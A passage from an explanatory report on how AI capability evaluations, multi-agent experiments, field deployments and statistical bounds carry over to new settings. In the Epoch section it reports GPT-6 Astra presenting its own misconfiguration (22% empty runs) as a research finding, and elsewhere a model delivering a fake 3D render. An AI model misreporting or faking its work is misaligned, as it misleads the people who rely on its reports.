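A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce memorized answers that it couldn't have worked out. In a statistical study, contamination of an old benchmark can look like progress, because newer models' training data is more likely to include the questions. Contamination can also distort predictions for a new task. If leaks add 10 points to a model's scores on the familiar tests, the formula will predict too high a score on a test that hasn't leaked.

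Zhang and colleagues report a suspicious result from a modified version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name. It scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. They didn't investigate the cause. They designed their 98% boundary so that isolated cases like this wouldn't affect it, but it would still rise if many models had been trained on the same test questions.

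They also looked for contamination among leading models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Models released before then couldn't have trained on its questions, while an older test, MATH-500, was available before any of the models came out. If later models had memorised AIME questions, they should do better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). This result doesn't rule out modest contamination of AIME, or contamination of MATH-500, which could have affected every model. Even a clear difference wouldn't have proved contamination, since a new training method might help more on harder problems.

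Shared ancestry causes a different error, which is to make the evidence look larger than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' four leaderboard periods, 633 of the models were modifications of a single base model, Llama 3 8B. These models share the same pretraining, and therefore much of the same knowledge and many of the same gaps. If n models have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as that of

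n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

unrelated models. For 100 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2. Error bars that treat all 100 as independent would be about seven times too narrow.

Related models can also make a held-out test too easy. Llama 3 8B was the base for models in all four periods, so each test of whether the boundary still held included new modifications of a model that had helped to set it. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to the smallest Llama 2 model, among others, and tested them on the larger Llama 2 models. Models with different bases can also be related if they learned from the same teacher model, as the DeepSeek-trained Qwen models in the ADeLe study did.

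The remedy is to hold out whole families, including every model built on the same base or trained on the same teacher's output. Zhang and colleagues did part of this for MATH Level 5 by plotting new models built on old bases separately from new families. Correctly predicting a family with no relatives in the fitting data is much better evidence that a formula will work for the next new family than correctly predicting another hundred modifications of Llama.

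## Experiments that combine several models

Correlations between test scores help forecast how one model will do on a new test, but they help little in forecasting how several models will do together. The flood agency could calculate only a range for the joint success rate of its two models. To narrow such a range, researchers have to connect real models and measure the results. Most of the recent experiments of this kind use agents built on language models.

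### Ways of arranging agents

In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before it, as the flood agency's river model does. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describe four other ways to build a team:

- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system pools their results at the end.
- A coordinator gives tasks to worker agents and combines what they send back.
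- Peers exchange messages directly and try to reach agreement.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its workers can also talk to each other.

### When a team beats a single agent

*Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared these four kinds of team with a single agent. The researchers, mostly from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of them on two more because Anthropic had withdrawn one. Testing each model as a single agent and in all four kinds of team gave 260 configurations. On each benchmark, every configuration had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so only the model and the arrangement differed. A typical team had three agents, plus a coordinator if the arrangement needed one.

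The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the detailed results. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +80.8% (coordinator) |
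| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9.2% (peers) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +5.6% (peers) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | about 33% | −19% (coordinator) | +2% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | about 50% | −15% (independent) | −2% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) | −39.1% (hybrid) |

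Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while another searches the news, and a coordinator can combine their findings. PlanCraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages about these tasks.

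The independent teams did badly partly because the researchers joined the teams' results together with no vote or comparison, so these figures are not evidence against majority voting.

The budgets may also have been less equal than intended. Coordinator teams succeeded about as often as single agents on the first four benchmarks (46.3% and 46.6%), but had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. That would make the losses on PlanCraft more striking, but some of the gains on Finance Agent may come from extra computation.

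### What the 17-fold figure measures

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. Kim and Liu describe this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Independent teams cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because the single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and even a team that always failed would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

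Kim and colleagues use two measures. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the agents' runs. The other measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On the first four benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For coordinator teams, the ratio was about 1.0.

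The coordinator does better than independent agents on both measures, so it is plausible that checking helps. Coordinator teams also left out necessary context less often (8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for the baseline). But the ratio of failure rates is the more useful measure for deciding whether to use a team, because it concerns finished tasks.

### Where coordination stops paying

On the first four benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, but the overhead of coordination remains. Kim and colleagues then tested this threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where in 94% of cases it correctly predicted whether extra agents would help.

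In the published scores, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (eight models on two benchmarks), counting teams as helping if the best of the four beat the single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano scored 5% as a single agent and 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 55%. The exception was GPT-5 on the same benchmark, which rose from 65% to 70% although the threshold predicted no gain.

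This is a real test on new benchmarks, and the threshold did much better than always predicting that a team would help, which would have been right in 10 of the 16 cases. However, each configuration had only 20 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 5 percentage points. In four of the ten cases where a team won, it solved only one more task than the single agent. Using the best of four noisy team scores also favors the team. And on Workbench, peers did slightly better than single agents that already averaged 62.9%.

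The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the preprint suggests. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all 260 configurations. One term in it raises the forecast for every arrangement when a single agent does well, which mostly reflects how easy the task is. Another term, the saturation effect itself, reduces the benefit of adding agents when a single agent does well. Results from the same benchmark aren't independent, and after the researchers allowed for this, the first term was still statistically significant (p = 0.004) but the saturation term was not (p = 0.105). A related term also remained significant (p = 0.030), with high error amplification hurting an arrangement's performance more when the single agent is strong.

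The journal version calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems right. Whether a model's success rate exceeds the threshold also depends on both the model and the task. A stronger model may need no team for today's tasks but benefit from one on tasks hard enough to bring its success rate below 45%.

### Predicting the best arrangement

The formula is meant to predict any configuration's success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measures of coordination such as the number of messages. Its accuracy is usually given as R², the share of the variation in success rates that the formula explains, measured on configurations not used to fit it.

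| Version | Configurations | R² with 4 parameters | R² with 20 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier (four benchmarks) | 180 | 0.283 | 0.513 |
| Final (six benchmarks) | 260 | 0.360 | 0.373 |

In the earlier version, the measures of coordination seemed to improve the forecasts greatly. After the researchers added two benchmarks, the full formula was hardly better than the simple one, probably because each arrangement has the same coordination values on every benchmark, so they can do little more than identify the arrangement. The earlier version also reported an R² of 0.89 when the researchers left out a whole benchmark, but the later one describes forecasting success rates on a new benchmark as a challenge.

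Yet the formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. The two results are compatible because errors that affect every arrangement equally don't change their order. Suppose the formula forecasts success rates of 50% for a single agent, 60% for a coordinator team and 55% for peers, and the real rates are 20%, 30% and 25%. Every forecast is 30 points too high, but the coordinator team still comes first. A benchmark that is harder than expected produces this kind of error.

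The 87% should also be read with caution. Kim and Liu write of "unseen tasks", but the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that were also in the fitting data. If peers are best for most models on a benchmark, picking peers for one more model isn't difficult. The preprint compares the formula with random choice (20% correct) and with a rule based only on the model's capability (54%). A rule that picks whatever worked best for the other models on the same benchmark would be a tougher comparison.

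Three newer models gave the formula a harder test, on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Arrangement | Forecast for all three | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 52% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Coordinator | 48% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Peers | 50% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The forecasts are the same for all three because the models have the same score on the capability index. The formula wrongly ranked the hybrid team first each time. It also ranked a single agent above coordinator teams and peers, although both did better with every model. The average error was 6 points for teams and 14 for single agents. The ranking therefore carried over to new configurations of familiar models and benchmarks, but not to slightly more capable models on a familiar benchmark.

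Even these models are well behind the leaders of late 2026, and the experiments were also small. A single agent could take at most 10 steps on a task, and the largest teams had nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell. Forecasting how a hundred agents would perform on a problem over several days would require extrapolating far beyond these experiments in team size, task length and model strength.

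### How often models make the same mistakes

A second model is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
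| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement, because accurate models will tend to agree on the true answer, which then counts as a shared error. When one model graded others, shared errors led it to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

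Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how often all of them fail on the same question. Correlations between pairs of models can't settle this. Suppose three models answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong, first pattern | Models that are wrong, second pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
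| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair is wrong together on one. But all three are wrong together on one question in the first pattern and on none in the second. A system that picks one of the three answers can therefore score at most 75% in the first pattern, but it could reach 100% in the second by always picking a correct answer.

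All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Its prediction was accurate for two models and got worse as the group grew, so testing pairs is a poor way to predict how often a large group will fail together. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a faulty answer key or automatic grader would also make every model look wrong.

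The format of the questions strongly affected how often all the models failed on the same question. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly in multiple-choice form, where even a weak model sometimes guesses right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of the questions. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore greatly understate how often models fail together in ordinary use.

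Using another company's model as a checker helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of models on whether claims were true, using small classifiers that read the models' internal activity to get each model's judgment. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models accepted the same false claim at similar rates, for 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

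This happens because joint errors depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are. Joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would usually do better to choose an accurate checker than an unrelated one. Adding more checkers also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

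### Why varied agents gain more than copies

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of identical agents with mixed teams on seven benchmarks. The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the mixed teams, the agents differed in model, persona (such as "expert mathematician") or both. The agents either voted or debated for four rounds.

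| Voting team | Agents | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical agents | 16 | 65.3% |
| Different personas | 8 | 65.4% |
| Different models | 4 | 67.3% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 67.7% |

Larger varied teams reached 76.9%, while identical agents never got above 65.5%. Debate gave similar results. Copies tend to reason the same way, so another copy's vote adds little new information.

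Yang and colleagues measure the variety in a team by its number of "effective channels". They turn each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how similar the outputs are. From the table of similarities they compute

K* = 2^H, with H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

Here the λs are the eigenvalues of the table, scaled to add up to 1. For two outputs with a similarity of s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two identical outputs count as 1 channel, two unrelated ones as 2, and two with a similarity of 0.9 as about 1.2. Computing K* doesn't require knowing the right answers, so developers could use it before deploying a team.

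K* generally rose with accuracy, but a higher K* can reflect superficial variety as well as useful variety. On a set of science questions, giving voting agents different personas raised K* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised K* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Variety helped most when correct lines of reasoning differed more from each other than incorrect ones did.

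The advantage of mixed teams over teams of copies is also partly due to how they were compared. The figure for identical agents is an average over three teams, one for each model, while a mixed team includes the best of the three models. A developer building a team of copies would probably have picked the best model.

Other studies suggest that the members need to be about equally good. Chen found that a majority vote among three models of unequal quality scored 10 points below the best member on average on a hard benchmark, because weaker models could outvote it. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models scored 2.7 points higher than three attempts by the best one. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that coordinator teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger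 members.

### How teams go wrong

Success rates don't show why a team failed, so for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of complete runs. Working with experts, they developed a classification of failures from 150 of these records. The experts agreed closely on how to apply it (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The team then used a language model to help apply the classification to more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks.

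*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the classification, which has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Failures of system design include agents that ignore their assigned role or fail to recognise when to stop. Failures between agents include restarting a conversation, drifting from the task and ignoring another agent's messages. The third group is missing or incorrect checks on the results.

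*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of how groups of agents failed on forecasting questions. When agents worked in a chain, later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence, so a chain needs checks between its steps. When agents worked as peers, criticism from the majority suppressed a correct minority view, so peers need some way to preserve disagreement.

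The list of failures may not apply to other kinds of team. Cemri and colleagues studied older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, in systems where agents shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of the original 14 failures, including lost conversation history, don't occur there, but some new failures do. A list of failed runs also can't show whether a single agent would have succeeded.

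Two other studies suggest that stronger models do not necessarily work better as a team. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models were told to help each other and could do so without losing anything, but the more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. A developer who replaces the models in a team with stronger ones therefore needs to test the team again, even if each new model does better alone.

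## What real work and deployed systems show

Researchers who test models on a benchmark choose the tasks, the budget and the scoring rule. In real use, customers bring their own tasks, inputs arrive incomplete or in the wrong format, and people decide what to do with the output. Evidence from real use can show that a benchmark overstates or understates what a model can do. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that an agent may fail a benchmark task it could otherwise have done because a website asked it to prove it was human.

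The main weakness of field evidence is a lack of control. If a hospital's results improve after it installs a new model, the cause may be the model, new staff or a milder winter. Often nobody has a full count of uses and failures either. Suppose the flood agency's system issues 10,000 forecasts in a year and 200 of them are badly wrong, but the agency records only the 40 that users report. If reports double the next year, the system may have got worse, or the agency may have issued twice as many forecasts. The 160 unreported failures probably also differ in kind from the reported ones, because people are much more likely to notice a flood warning with no flood than a river forecast that is 30 centimetres too low on a dry day.

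### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of unreported failures by having its staff grade every output by hand. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, *Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

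A model's score was the share of the items on Epoch's grading list that its work satisfied, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The list contained the standards that Epoch applies to its own employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models:

| Round | Model | Capability index | Score on Epoch's tasks |
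| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 65% |

Between the two rounds, both companies' models scored higher on the index, but only Anthropic's did better on Epoch's tasks. Someone who had only the index would have expected the November models to do about equally well on the tasks.

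The size of the gap is uncertain. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, each task counts for roughly 9 points of the average, so poor results on two or three tasks could account for all 17 points by which GPT-6.2 Astra trailed. Each task was attempted only once, so some of the gap could be bad luck. All the graders work at Epoch, and another employer might care about different things.

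No model met the employee standard on any task in November, although two Claude models met the standard Epoch would expect of a contractor on the task of analysing a data centre. Work that scores 82% is less useful than the score suggests, because somebody has to check all of it to find the 18% that is wrong, which may also be the hardest part. In a pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Asking a model to review its own work may not catch such errors, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

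Epoch's tasks are not a random sample of its work either. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but it makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

How models rank depends on whose work they are tested on. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering. This is consistent with Epoch's result, because a chip designer and a research institute can both be right to prefer different models. Neither could have used the index to find out which model to choose.

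### What automatic graders miss

Grading by hand is slow, so most benchmarks use automatic tests or another model as the judge. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review on software tasks. It sampled one run per task and had people judge whether a project could accept an AI agent's code without substantial extra work. The automatic tests measured only whether the code worked, while the reviewers looked for missing functions, poor documentation, inadequate tests and badly written code. The agent often wrote code that worked but that a project couldn't use as it stood.

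The problem is worse when the judge can't use the software the work was made with. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a freelance design project for which GPT-5.5 delivered a fake 3D render. To notice this, a judge has to open the project file and inspect the shapes, and an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that. The judge misses the fault because of the same weakness that spoiled the work, much as shared errors led models to overrate each other's answers in the experiments on combined models.

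Even careful results from real work go out of date quickly. Import AI (2026) reports that AI systems' success rate on the freelance projects tested by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. A company that had ruled out automation because of the first figure would, within nine months, have been relying on a rate less than a sixth of the new one, although the systems still failed at most projects.

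### Legal research tools

Lawyers need answers that cite real cases and describe them correctly. Several companies sell research tools that search a legal database and have a language model write an answer from the results. Some advertised that their tools avoid hallucinations, or that the citations are free of them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* by asking the tools just over 200 legal questions and grading the answers by hand.

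An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%, so searching a database helped but still left many hallucinations. Answers could also fall short without hallucinating. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

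A vendor's claim about citations can be true even when the answer is wrong. A link may lead to a real case that a later court overruled, or to one in which the court decided the opposite of what the tool reports. Even if the database and the model each work as designed, the combination can mislead a lawyer who checks only that the case exists.

This study tested the products that lawyers actually used, not just the models inside them. But the researchers wrote the questions, and some were deliberately difficult, such as those based on a false premise. The 17% therefore doesn't estimate how often lawyers receive a false answer in ordinary work. With about 200 questions, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. The products have also changed since the tests in 2024, so the figures are now more useful as a reason to doubt advertised claims than as a measure of any current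 tool.

### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, sold a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

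Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the results for 38,455 hospital stays were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
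| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Most of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

A later Michigan study by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests part of the reason. The model's AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did no better than chance. Patient records contain doctors' orders for tests and drugs, so a model can appear to predict sepsis when it is detecting that a doctor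 already suspects it. This raises its score in tests on old records, but in use the model would be telling doctors what they already suspect.

One hospital's result may not apply to the next, either. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons et al., 2023) found that the same model's performance differed considerably between hospitals in a single network. It tended to be worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses. A tenth hospital could use these patterns to guess whether the model would perform poorly there. To learn how many cases it would catch, the hospital would still need to run it on its own patients without showing doctors the alerts.

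### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest field evidence in medicine comes from a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so differences between the women can't easily explain the results.

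Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those working without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

These percentages need some care, because nobody knows about every cancer in a screened population. The researchers counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment:

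| Group | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |

The groups were almost the same size. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, screening would still have found 338 of its 431 cancers (78.4%). Most of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening rather than from the 12% drop in interval cancers, which was not statistically significant. Finding more cancers early is usually good, but some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up would show how many of the additional cancers were of this kind.

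The trial tested the complete procedure, including the rule for assigning radiologists and how the radiologists used the AI's marks. A calculation from the separate accuracies of the software and the radiologists couldn't have given the same assurance, because radiologists may trust the software too much or ignore it. The trial also followed women long enough to count cancers that the screening missed, which wouldn't be counted in a log of complaints.

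It doesn't show how the procedure would work elsewhere. In the United States, for example, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to save, and AI would be compared with a single reading instead of two. Less experienced radiologists might rely on the marks more. A new version of the software might give different risk scores to the same images, which would change the number of radiologists who read each one. Running the old and new versions on stored mammograms with known outcomes would reveal large differences at little expense, but it couldn't show how radiologists would respond to the new marks.

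### Incidents in combined systems

Once a system is in use, its operators mostly learn about failures from incident reports. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classified 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components and found 23 kinds of failure. They grouped these by where the failure began:

| Origin | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 38 | The search index no longer matches the documents |
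| Generation | 31 | The model invents an answer from irrelevant text |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | The system repeats a failed step endlessly |
| Integration | 24 | Two components encode text differently |

In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, but the part of the system that handled users' questions kept using the old model. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but many were irrelevant. The language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Each component passed its own checks. In contract terms, the language model's guarantee depended on receiving relevant documents, and nobody was monitoring whether it did.

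These cases are a useful checklist, and they include faults in search indexes and data formats that laboratory studies of agent teams mostly don't cover. The counts are much less reliable. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public issue trackers and post-mortems of 12 open-source projects, mainly software for building such systems. The other 53 were anonymised reports from a few companies. Paul and Nandy don't know how many times these systems ran without trouble, so the 38 retrieval incidents don't show that retrieval fails more often per use than tools do.

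Paul and Nandy also included only incidents that had a documented cause and had affected users or alerted the staff on call. They report that 51% of these incidents were silent, meaning that the system kept passing its checks while giving wrong output. Silent incidents took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true share of silent failures and their average detection time are probably both higher, since the criteria must have excluded many silent failures, including all those that nobody discovered.

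At least one of the stories can't have happened as described. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when it passed between two programs, which made a test for exact equality fail and the system drop 23% of its results. But both programming languages use a standard number format in which these are the same number, so the test would have succeeded. The fault may have been real but had a different cause. Since readers can't check the anonymised reports, this error is a reason to be cautious about the other reported causes too.

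Paul and Nandy also tested remedies, but on a purpose-built system with six components, not in production. They deliberately caused one fault of each kind, 100 times with and without each remedy. Checks on the quality of what one component passes to the next caught 73% of the silent failures. Cutting off a component after repeated errors reduced the average number of components affected from 3.8 to 0.4. They chose the faults from their own list, so the remedies were tested only on known problems. They also warn against treating the percentages as guarantees for other systems.

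A simpler precaution is to grade a random sample of outputs regularly, whether or not anybody complains. In another of their incidents, a quality score for answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59 and nobody noticed for eleven days. If we treat those scores as the share of correct answers, a daily sample of 50 would have contained about 41 correct ones before the fault and about 30 after, so the operators would probably have noticed on the first day.

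## Testing, statistical bounds and formal proof

Developers can also grade a system on randomly chosen cases before release. If it never fails, they can calculate how high its failure rate could plausibly be. Other methods can give stronger or more specific assurances, but each covers only some changes in scale, domain or composition.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest plausible failure rate, developers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

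(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. After 300 trials without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

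If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, that record supports, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate below three per million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the rate is probably below one per million miles, but a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure.

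The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the trials. If 30 of the 300 trials used hard cases, the bound for hard cases alone is about 10%. If half of a customer's cases are hard, the system's overall failure rate for that customer could be almost 5%, even if it never fails on easy cases. The mix can also change unintentionally. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

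The count of trials starts again at zero for each new version of the model. Rerunning the old test cases helps only if the developers haven't used them to fix failures, since the new version may otherwise do unusually well on them.

Combining a model with another has a similar effect. If the flood agency's river model passes 300 trials on measured rainfall, those trials give no bound on its failure rate when it uses another model's rainfall forecasts. Testing the two models together in 300 trials without a failure does give a 1% bound on the combination's failure rate, without any assumption about how their errors overlap.

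These statistical bounds hold only when cases are chosen at random, so they don't apply when an attacker is deliberately looking for failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

### Error margins from past errors

Conformal prediction adds margins to a model's outputs and guarantees how often the margins will contain the right answer. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the formula for the usual version, which would work like this for temperature forecasts:

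1. Set aside some days that the model didn't train on, say n = 99. These are the calibration data.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each of these days.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, say 10%, and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here k is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 2.4 degrees.
5. Give every new forecast a margin of 2.4 degrees either way.

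The guarantee requires the old days and the new day to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the hundred days is equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument works for any model of any size, although a bad model gets wide margins.

The 90% coverage is an average, and coverage can be much lower for some kinds of cases. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) applies the method to models that find the moment in a video matching a description. One model's margins contained the right answer 88% of the time overall, but only 75% in the "Long" category.

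If the cases change, the days are no longer exchangeable. *C-GRPO* (2026) limits the loss of coverage when the relation between cases and answers stays the same. Coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of cases, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With a distance of 0.2, coverage of 90% could fall to 70%. If the relation changes too, the distance has to include the correct answers, so estimating it requires labels from the new setting.

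The actual loss of coverage varies widely. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain tasks that went through the same change at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight, but their results were almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to lose the most coverage.

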